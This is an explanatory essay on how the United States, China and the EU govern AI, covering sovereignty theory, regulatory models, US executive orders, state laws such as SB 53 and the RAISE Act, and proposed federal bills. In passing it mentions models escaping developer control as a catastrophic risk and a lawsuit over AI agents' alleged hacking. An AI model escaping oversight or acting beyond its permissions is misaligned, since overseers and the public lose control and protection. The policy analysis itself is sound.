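# Algorithmic sovereignty: how the United States, China and the European Union control AI

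## Algorithmic sovereignty, digital humanism and the three models

Algorithmic sovereignty is a state's ability to decide how companies and public bodies build, supply and use the AI systems that matter within its borders. These include the recommendation software that orders social media feeds, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the automated tools that employers and public authorities use to make decisions about people. Most states own few of these systems. A handful of companies, mainly American and Chinese, develop the most capable models, and a chatbot used in Lyon or Nairobi may run on chips, data centres and software from several other countries.

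The United States, China and the European Union try to control AI in different ways. On the usual account, the US government leaves most decisions to companies, the Chinese state sets the direction and companies follow it, and EU legislators bind companies with laws that protect fundamental rights. Some people connect the European approach with digital humanism, the view that human values and democratic institutions should shape technology. Scholars disagree about how well this account fits, and changes in American policy since 2025 have sharpened the disagreement.

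### From territory to algorithms

In 1576, the French jurist Jean Bodin gave the classic definition of sovereignty as the highest, absolute and perpetual power over the members of a commonwealth. Pierucci (2025), in *Sovereignty in the Digital Era*, uses the political scientist Daniel Philpott's modern definition, "supreme legitimate authority within a territory". Authority here means a recognised right to rule, not just the strength to do so. It is supreme because no other body inside the territory outranks it, and it ends at the border. Pierucci also separates de jure sovereignty, which international law and other states recognise, from de facto sovereignty, the power a government actually exercises. A government can have full recognition and still be unable to enforce its laws or collect its taxes.

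Computer networks complicate the territorial part of the definition. In the 1990s many writers expected states to matter less online, and John Perry Barlow's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) became the best-known statement of that hope. *Digital sovereignty* (Pohle and Thiel, 2020) describes how this view lost influence. Companies rebuilt much of the internet as closed services, which are easier to observe and steer than an open network, and states learned to enforce national law on them. Around the turn of the century, Chinese writers had begun to speak of "cyber sovereignty" as a way to resist American digital power. French politicians later took up a similar idea against Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. The idea gained more support after 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much of the world's communications US intelligence agencies were collecting.

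Digital sovereignty now roughly means control over data, networks, hardware and software, though Pierucci finds no universally accepted definition. The political scientist Milton Mueller rejects the idea, arguing that cyberspace is a global commons and that attempts to divide it among states tend to be authoritarian. Scassa (2023), in *Sovereignty and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states use the term for their AI and data policies, Indigenous communities use it for control over data about themselves, and others apply it to individuals. According to *Three actors, eight models*, by Lawo, Stevens and Berkholz, political scientists usually have a nation in mind, researchers in information systems an organisation, and researchers in human-computer interaction a person's privacy and autonomy. Pohle and Thiel conclude that the term is less a legal concept than a political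 practice, because people who invoke it are mostly describing what they want governments to do. Cámara and Schoemaker report that France and Germany set up a joint task force in November 2025 that is supposed to produce, among other things, indicators of sovereignty for cloud services and AI.

"Algorithmic sovereignty" is an even less settled term for the part of digital sovereignty that concerns systems which rank, predict, generate and decide. The software developer Jaromil used it as the title of a doctoral dissertation at the University of Plymouth in 2018, according to MAIZE's *The quest for digital sovereignty*. P2P Foundation's *European Observatory on Algorithmic Sovereignty* describes a civil-society project, AlgoSov, that used the phrase to ask how much human agency remains when hidden algorithms govern so much of life.

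Other writers come closer to the state-centred sense of algorithmic sovereignty, though they don't always use the phrase. In *Algorithmic Foreign Influence*, Toma (2025) treats recommendation algorithms under foreign control as a form of foreign influence, citing Kenya, where Mozilla researchers found TikTok's system amplifying ethnic tension before the 2022 elections. In *Algorithmic Empire and the New Digital Colonialism*, Appleton (2025) argues that AI governance is a constitutional question of sovereignty. In Appleton's account, the American, Chinese and European approaches become part of technical systems that other countries adopt, so a state that waits too long will inherit arrangements others designed.

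### Control and consent

In spring 2020 several governments tried to build smartphone apps to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. The apps worked badly, partly because Apple's and Google's phone software stopped them from sending Bluetooth signals once the user closed them. In May the two companies released an interface that solved the problem, but designed it so that health authorities could not assemble a central database of infections. The United Kingdom and Germany accepted those terms after their own attempts ran into difficulty. France found them too restrictive and built its own app.

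Roberts (2024) uses the episode to argue that most writing on digital sovereignty stops too early, because it covers who controls a technology but not whether they should. Roberts borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition of control as the ability to influence something and its behaviour, and to correct it when it departs from that influence. Control becomes authority only when it is legitimate, which for Roberts requires the consent of the people the technology affects. They can give it through "input", meaning a say in decisions, such as voting, or robust transparency and accountability, or through "output", when whoever is in control serves public needs well. Applying this test to the large technology companies' role in AI, Roberts finds a high degree of control, weak input legitimacy and doubtful output legitimacy, and concludes that the companies are only "quasi-sovereigns".

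Philosophers have long objected to consent theories on the grounds that citizens never really agree to a state's rule, and that voting is no substitute because people vote under a coercive power they cannot leave. Roberts replies that the standard here is more modest because it concerns consent to control over some part of digital technology, whereas a state's claim to obedience covers everything up to conscription. This reply is persuasive for a service that people can decline, but less so for an AI system that a welfare office or an employer uses on them, since they have no more choice about that than about the state.

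A government can have much more of one kind of sovereignty than the other. One that commands its AI companies but holds no competitive elections has a great deal of control, but must base its claim to consent mainly on results. A parliament in a country with no AI industry may have a strong democratic mandate but hardly any control. Roberts's standard is also hard to apply across borders, because a law or an export ban can affect millions of people who had no vote on it. Algorithmic sovereignty, defined as an ability, is a form of control. Whether the people affected have consented is a separate question that applies to all three powers.

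### Digital humanism

Digital humanism is a view about what purpose the control of AI should serve. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld published a book under that title in German in 2018. Hannes Werthner, then dean of informatics at the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien), adopted the term and called a workshop the following year. The workshop produced the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), which had 32 authors, many of them computer scientists. The initiative now has more than 1,000 signatories.

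The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism starts from the premise that technology is not neutral. Designers build values and economic interests into software, often invisibly, so people can choose to build in different ones. The manifesto therefore says that "We must shape technologies in accordance with human values and needs". Several of its eleven principles concern universities, research and teaching, but others amount to a political programme. It calls for laws, written after broad public debate, that make algorithms fair, accountable and transparent. It also calls for regulators to act against technology monopolies, because "Governments should not leave all decisions to markets." Finally, it says that humans should make any decision that could affect human rights, with automated systems only supporting them.

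The manifesto does not mention the European Union or sovereignty, but both had become central to the movement by 2025. That February, the movement published an open letter describing EU digital law as a framework for safeguarding "humanistic and democratic values". The letter calls for full enforcement and supports more European integration and investment as a condition of the EU's digital sovereignty. It became a petition to the European Parliament, whose petitions committee heard it on 16 July 2025. Digital Humanism Initiative's *Written response to our petition by the European Commission* records unanimous support from the political parties there. In September, the group responded to American criticism of EU law with Digital Humanism Initiative's *In Defense of Dignity and Independence*, which argues that the US government really objected to these laws because they limit the power of American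 technology giants.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission itself proposed amending the EU's AI Act of 2024, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Niestadt (2026) writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the amendments are meant to solve problems of implementation and reduce the regulatory burden. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Digital Omnibus Threatens EU Regulation* called the result an "unjustified and dangerous pause". Parliament adopted the omnibus in June 2026. A contributor to Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, dismissed the changes as more cosmetic than real. Metakides (2026), in the lecture *Digital Humanism* a month after the vote, was still optimistic about the Act's prospects. Metakides answered the claim that regulation will let China pull ahead by saying that China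 has tight and enforceable regulation of its own.

The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it power, and each law must name its legal basis. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the law professor Pierre Larouche for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), sets out the bases of the AI Act. The main one is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that products and services can move within the internal market. Without a common law, a company selling an AI system across Europe could face 27 different sets of rules. Article 16, on personal data, is the basis for some of the Act's provisions. The Act's structure comes from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's product safety system, which also covers products such as toys and machinery.

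The AI Act's basis in market law is poor evidence of motive, because the EU has no general power to legislate on human rights. Even legislators who cared only about those rights would have needed a market basis. Article 114 also requires a high level of protection for health, safety, the environment and consumers, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the legislators whichever article they use. Larouche observes that most of the Act's provisions concern preventing harm and protecting rights. The influence of digital humanism is harder to establish. The manifesto appeared two years before the Commission proposed the Act, and some of its demands resemble parts of the law, but the Charter and EU data protection law already contained much of the same thinking. The movement defends EU law and uses the same language of rights, but there is little evidence that the Act's ideas came from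 it.

### Bradford's three models

The three-way comparison in its usual form comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University whose book *Digital Empires* came out in 2023. In an extract reprinted in 2024, she calls the United States, China and the EU "digital empires" because each has developed its own way of governing the digital economy and exports it. The models differ in whose interests governments tend to favour when they have to choose.

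The priorities of the American, market-driven model are free speech, a free internet and incentives to innovate. Its supporters argue that government should play a small role because intervention makes markets less efficient and threatens liberty. Bradford identifies national security as the one standing exception. Critics blame this model for private surveillance, manipulative advertising and the spread of disinformation.

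China's model is state-driven. The government wants technological leadership, social stability and control over what citizens say to each other. For years it regulated its technology companies lightly, and in return they carried out surveillance and censorship for it. It later decided that the largest had grown too powerful and used antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent. Bradford doesn't see this shift as a change of model, because both policies kept the state in command.

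The EU's model is rights-driven. European legislators treat regulation as necessary to protect individuals, democratic institutions and a fair distribution of the gains from technology. They weigh free speech against other rights, including privacy and dignity, whereas the American tradition gives speech priority. Opponents say this approach holds back innovation in Europe, and point out that Europe has produced few technology giants.

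Applied to AI, the three models differ in who makes the decisions. In a platform-led model, the private companies that own the AI models, clouds and apps make most of the rules for them. In a state-directed model, the state sets the goals of AI development and companies work within them. In a regulatory model, companies stay independent but must meet legal duties, which legislators justify on grounds of safety and fundamental rights.

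Bradford never presents the models as pure types. "Markets do not always win in the US", she writes, and the Chinese state does not control everything. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy* (2023), an interview with her, adds that the American model never existed in a pure form. This makes the theory harder to refute, since a single exception is not evidence against it. The theory would be weakened if one of the three powers repeatedly failed to fall back on its supposed principle in hard cases.

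Bradford's forecast in *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* was bolder than her typology. She argued that the American model was losing support abroad and at home, that other countries would increasingly choose between the European and Chinese models, and that the United States would have to join forces with the EU or accept growing Chinese influence. One review of the book, *Anu Bradford, Digital Empires*, detected wishful thinking and asked what would happen if Donald Trump or someone like him became president again. Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, doubts both the typology and the forecast. He expects the conflict between the United States and China to limit common rules to less important questions, and sees no "meaningful European hegemony" in whatever agreement remains. His examples include the 2024 law in which Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner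 to sell the app or face a ban. A contributor to Lawfare sees the same law as part of the US government's longer shift from condemning other countries' barriers to digital trade to building its own.

The case for European influence depends on the Brussels effect, Bradford's earlier term for companies or governments adopting EU rules beyond the EU market. In an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, she described it as the EU's unilateral ability to regulate global markets. In the de facto form, a multinational company applies the EU standard everywhere because it cannot afford to give up European customers and finds it expensive to make a separate product for them. In the de jure form, foreign governments copy the EU rule into their own law. The Cato Institute's *Brussels Effect* connects the two forms through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. American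 technology companies first worried about what the law would cost them, and once they had to comply worldwide, they lobbied Congress to make use of it.

The Brussels effect differs from extraterritorial reach, in which one jurisdiction's law applies to conduct or companies outside its borders. A Californian company that serves users in Spain must obey the GDPR for those users because the law covers them. If the company also gives users in Texas the same protections, that is the Brussels effect, and the company can stop whenever it finds it cheaper to treat the two groups differently. How far the effect has spread the AI Act's rules abroad is disputed.

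### The two-axis scheme

Larouche's May 2026 report for CERRE replaces Bradford's three labels with a map. It begins with the aims of AI policy, which are much the same for all governments and include preventing harm, protecting rights, encouraging innovation and guarding national security. Governments differ in which aims they put first. The map then shows how they use two levers to pursue them.

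The vertical axis measures direct state control, which for Larouche requires both the will and the means. A government scores low if it wants to command its AI industry but lacks the means, or if it has the means but has credibly promised not to use them.

The horizontal axis measures private power. On the far left, no company has much power of its own, and on the far right, a few companies shape the whole industry. Governments influence private power indirectly, mainly through competition law. The axes affect each other. Officials can easily monitor a few large companies, but those companies can bargain with the state on nearly equal terms and may capture it. Many small companies are harder to monitor but less able to resist when the state acts.

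The two axes form four quadrants. The lower right combines weak state control with concentrated private power, and many governments believe this is the current situation. In the upper right, a strong state restrains strong companies through regulation. In the upper left, the state is strong and companies have little independent power, because they serve the state's aims or have merged their interests with it. In the lower left, neither the state nor any company dominates, which leaves the most room for unplanned developments.

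| Power | Direct state control | Private power | Grounds in the CERRE report |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Strong | Dispersed, in the sense that companies serve state goals | National plans since 2017 treat private companies as instruments of policy |
| United States, federal policy since July 2025 | Rising | Moving towards the Chinese position | The AI Action Plan covers energy, chips, data centres and models as national assets |
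| European Union | Strong, through regulation | Concentrated, but EU policy pushes towards dispersal | The AI Act, competition law and the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest platforms |
| "Middle powers" such as the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore | Modest | Concentrated, largely in foreign hands | Governments rely on guidelines and existing law |

The last step is to ask whether each government wants common international rules, and with whom. Larouche finds the American position more confrontational than the Chinese one, and recommends that the EU ally itself with the middle powers and move towards the lower left.

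In a footnote, Larouche praises *Digital Empires* but says that it "already appears dated" because so much has changed since 2023, above all in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 moved federal policy up the vertical axis. President Trump revoked it in 2025, while antitrust cases against the largest technology companies continued, and for some months federal policy seemed to rely on competition instead of regulation. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 then described AI as a race that the United States must win and proposed federal action at every layer of the industry. Larouche concludes that this brings federal policy closer to China's, where the state and private companies work closely together.

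He calls this "a fair reading" of the plan, but it is an inference, since the plan contains surprisingly little about private companies. He considers whether the companies have captured the government, but favors the view that the government means to interfere more in their business, citing among other things the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He sees a resemblance in the two countries' policy tools, but they still differ in substance. Chinese planners concentrate on spreading AI through the whole economy, while American planners concentrate on AI itself, and several US states have passed safety laws that the federal government opposes.

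Velliet's *Trump II and Digital Governance* (2026) instead describes the same administration as waging a "systematic deregulation campaign" that has dismantled frameworks for AI, cybersecurity and content moderation. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a government can remove general safety duties while giving individual companies instructions in the name of national security. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) describes the companies and the federal government as a ruling coalition whose members also fight each other.

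The map cannot show which of these is right, because a country can move left either when competition breaks up its large companies or when the state brings them under its control. Larouche adds that even if the companies had captured the state, the result would be the same single centre of power. Companies obeying officials and officials obeying companies therefore occupy the same corner. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are still large, so placing the United States on the left depends on a judgement about who gives the orders, which the horizontal axis does not measure.

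The report also discloses "support and/or input" from Amazon, Microsoft, the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT and the Indian IT company TCS, all members of CERRE, and further input from Samsung. CERRE states that these organisations bear no responsibility for the contents and that the views are the author's own. Some of the conclusions suit large cloud companies. Larouche thinks private power in AI is more contested than policymakers assume, and cites an Amazon service as a sign that AI is becoming a commodity. But he also wants the EU to keep enforcing competition law and the Digital Markets Act against such companies, which they would probably not want.

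### Four means of control

Bradford's models and Larouche's vertical axis both group very different acts of government together. Fining a company for breaking a published law and telephoning its chief executive are both forms of state control, but they put the company in different positions. It helps to separate four means of control: making rules, directing companies, owning the technology and denying it to others.

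Making rules means imposing legal duties on every company of a certain kind, as the AI Act does. Companies can read the duties in advance, choose how to meet them and challenge the regulator in court.

Directing companies means getting a particular company to do a particular thing, through an order, a licence, a contract or informal pressure. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* also quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Larouche had this kind of government conduct in mind in his report a month earlier.

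Owning the technology means owning some part of the AI stack, the layers an AI service depends on: energy, chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. The owner sets the terms of use, as Apple and Google did for the contact-tracing apps. Most owners are companies, which *Digital Disintegration* calls "digital warlords" because they decide who gets access to advanced AI and on what conditions. A state benefits from their ownership only to the extent that it can make them do what it wants.

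Denying the technology to others requires a chokepoint, a layer of the stack with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut off everyone else. Political scientists call the use of such chokepoints weaponised interdependence. Chips are the usual example, but in mid-2026 the US government applied the same method to models it did not own, directing their owner, Anthropic, to refuse foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that this worked against the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad.

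Each of the four forms of control has a different weakness. A rule binds a foreign company only while that company wants access to the market or keeps assets there. A government can direct only the companies within its reach, and some of them can move. Owners need customers, who may come to resent depending on them. Denying a country access works only until it finds or builds a substitute.

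## United States: companies' own safety rules and the fight over state AI laws

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The companies that build them therefore mostly decide how dangerous a model can be before they hold it back, which is the main reason the United States counts as the platform-led case. California and New York have begun writing their own rules. The Trump administration wants Congress to override such state laws, and at least one company, Anthropic, has drafted a federal law to replace them.

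### Safety frameworks and pauses

In a safety framework, a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the policy defined levels of capability and matched each one with a set of protections. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models into risk categories.

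Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, the old rule required the company to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The new version allows a more flexible response. One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument is partly convincing, because if only the most careful company stops, a less careful one will still build the dangerous model. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause does little to restrain a company in a race if it lapses when rivals are ahead.

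Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a safety roadmap, published risk reports and a procedure for outside experts to review them. It also makes recommendations for the whole industry. Outsiders therefore check some of the company's work, but under rules that Anthropic wrote and can change. The company calls the policy a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026) and had revised version 3.0 three times by 26 May.

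Both companies have paused some of their work since then. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because of a security problem in its own research, as it explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said Anthropic needed the time to improve security and alignment (making models act as intended), and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.

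These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes stop without a law requiring it, and in Anthropic's case without having pledged to. Each company also decided for itself when to stop, for how long and what counted as enough improvement. The practical effect may be small. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

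### Federal policy from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the Biden administration that they would test their models' security before releasing them. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry. It did not require models to pass the tests, but it meant that officials would learn about dangerous models from their developers.

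President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and three days later ordered a new plan. The domestic part of the resulting AI Action Plan, published that July, treats regulation mainly as an obstacle. It directs agencies to look for federal rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws when they award discretionary funds for AI. It also says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but does not explain which laws those are. The plan assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that cannot block a model's release, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

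A further order, number 14409, set up a voluntary review in June 2026. Developers can give the government exclusive access to a new model for up to thirty days before a wider release. The director of the National Security Agency then uses classified tests to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". By that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed review agreements with CAISI. These arrangements may not be entirely voluntary. The administration got OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict access to their newest models that same month, and a company thinking of refusing a review has to consider what else the government might do to it.

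### How Executive Order 14365 works against state laws

Republicans in the House of Representatives first tried to stop state AI laws by statute. In May 2025 they put a ten-year ban on such laws into a tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to take it out. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which relies on powers the executive branch already has or claims to have.

The order requires the Attorney General to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department must list the state laws it considers onerous, and states with such laws can lose part of their funding from a $42 billion broadband programme. Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. The order also calls on the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether federal rules could displace some state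 requirements.

Finally, the order directs White House advisers to write a proposal for Congress that would override state AI laws. The order's best-known exemptions apply to this proposal, which must leave alone state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The exemptions do not formally prevent the task force from suing over such laws.

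None of this pre-empts, or displaces, a state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes. An executive order, which is the president's instruction to the executive branch, can override state law only if Congress or the Constitution has given the president the power to do so.

Each method in Executive Order 14365 therefore needs a legal basis outside the order itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. It could argue that a state interferes with interstate commerce when it regulates a model that a company sells nationwide. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on the sale of pork, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. An agency can add conditions to grants only where a statute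 allows it, because the power to spend belongs to Congress.

Even without a victory in court, the order may lead to weaker state laws if legislators fear a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money. Colorado is a possible example. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which the order had criticised, with a narrower one that mainly requires companies to tell people when they use AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. But business groups had opposed the original law from the beginning, and the legislature had already postponed it before Trump signed the order. California, by contrast, added to its AI rules in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent audits of AI systems.

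The administration sent its recommendations to Congress in March 2026. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, they would keep general state laws on fraud, consumer protection and children but stop states from regulating AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". This argument is stronger for development than for use, because a company trains a frontier model once for customers everywhere and cannot easily train another for California, whereas a landlord in Denver who screens tenants with AI is acting in one place. Because customers everywhere use the same model, one state's law is also valuable to people elsewhere, who can read the safety report that a company publishes for California.

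### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. A year later he signed a more modest law, SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Both laws deal with catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, finds the two laws very similar in structure.

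| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Expected on 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Same |
| Large developer, with the most duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

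SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their models from theft. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses and the risks they found. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

Neither law sets a minimum level of safety for models. The company still decides which risks are acceptable, and SB 53 makes its published framework enforceable. If the company makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Under SB 53, a company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as long as it announced the change. The fines are also low. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that counts as large, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

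The laws' modest requirements probably helped them pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the strictest state bills failed while those close to existing industry practice became law.

A dispute over OpenAI soon raised the question of how a state can tell whether a company has followed its own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that the release broke SB 53. OpenAI answered that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty under the law, so the watchdog could not sue for one.

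The federal government does not appear to have sued over either SB 53 or the RAISE Act. California's law has been in force for eleven months, and bills in Congress are now the clearest threat to it.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June. The draft took most of its duties from the state laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, but added regular audits. Under the draft, every large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. These auditors would need a federal licence and would see the company's unredacted documents.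 Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day of a violation would count separately.

In exchange, the June draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI and apply their general laws to it. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers of all sizes to publish summaries of their training data. Transparency duties would instead fall mainly on frontier developers.

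Courts would have to decide many cases near the line between development and use, such as a chatbot law that forces a company to train its model differently. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but wanted narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers before Congress passed it.

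On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill also requires outside evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Developers would also hire their own auditors under the June draft. A licence that the government can refuse or withdraw is therefore an important safeguard against auditors who go easy on their clients.

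The Anthropic draft makes it hard to block a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to show a federal court a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Under the June draft, by contrast, federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction when a developer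 broke the law.

Both proposals would pre-empt SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315, but not child safety laws. Anthropic's version would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is today. Under Anthropic's version, the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would have to come from Congress. The June draft let the department write more detailed rules as the technology changed.

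Hashim concedes that Anthropic's text improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research. A reasonable argument for involving a judge is that a court hearing protects a developer from officials who want to punish it for something else. The administration had restricted Anthropic's models by directive only four months earlier, and was in a separate dispute with the company over military use.

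But judges can provide that protection without making the government prove its case before it acts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, describes a third bill, which Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating. The government could block certain models that it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. In an emergency, this could keep a dangerous model out of use during the court case. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September.

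Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the criticism within days. He said that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted to see in law, called the wording on pre-emption "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his statement and disputes it.

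By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither proposal. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this change could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

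### Arguments for and against company rules

People who want to leave safety rules to the companies usually begin by arguing that governments act too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow, and writes that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Amodei wants governments to act faster, but the same facts can support leaving the details to developers. A legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations will miss a dangerous model that needs less computing power. A company can change its tests as soon as it sees a new risk, although it can also weaken them just as quickly.

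The companies know their models best. According to GovAI, their safety frameworks became a foundation for binding rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Critics of state AI laws argue that many different laws would slow American developers down, especially small firms. This is a fair criticism of a law such as AB 2013, which applies to start-ups and open-source developers. It is a much weaker criticism of SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

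Critics reply that a company has a conflict of interest when it judges whether its own product is safe enough to sell. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the companies. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single AI company can slow down unless regulators are involved. They have an interest in rules that would bind their rivals, but their reasoning fits what happened in February. Anthropic gave up a burdensome promise because competitors had not made the same one, and no regulator could hold it to that promise.

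Expertise also becomes a problem when only the company knows what went wrong. In August 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into a security incident involving OpenAI's models. He served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

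California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld the full list of incidents it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). California still has to prove these allegations. If they are true, the state had to sue partly to find out what happened inside the company.

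## United States: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

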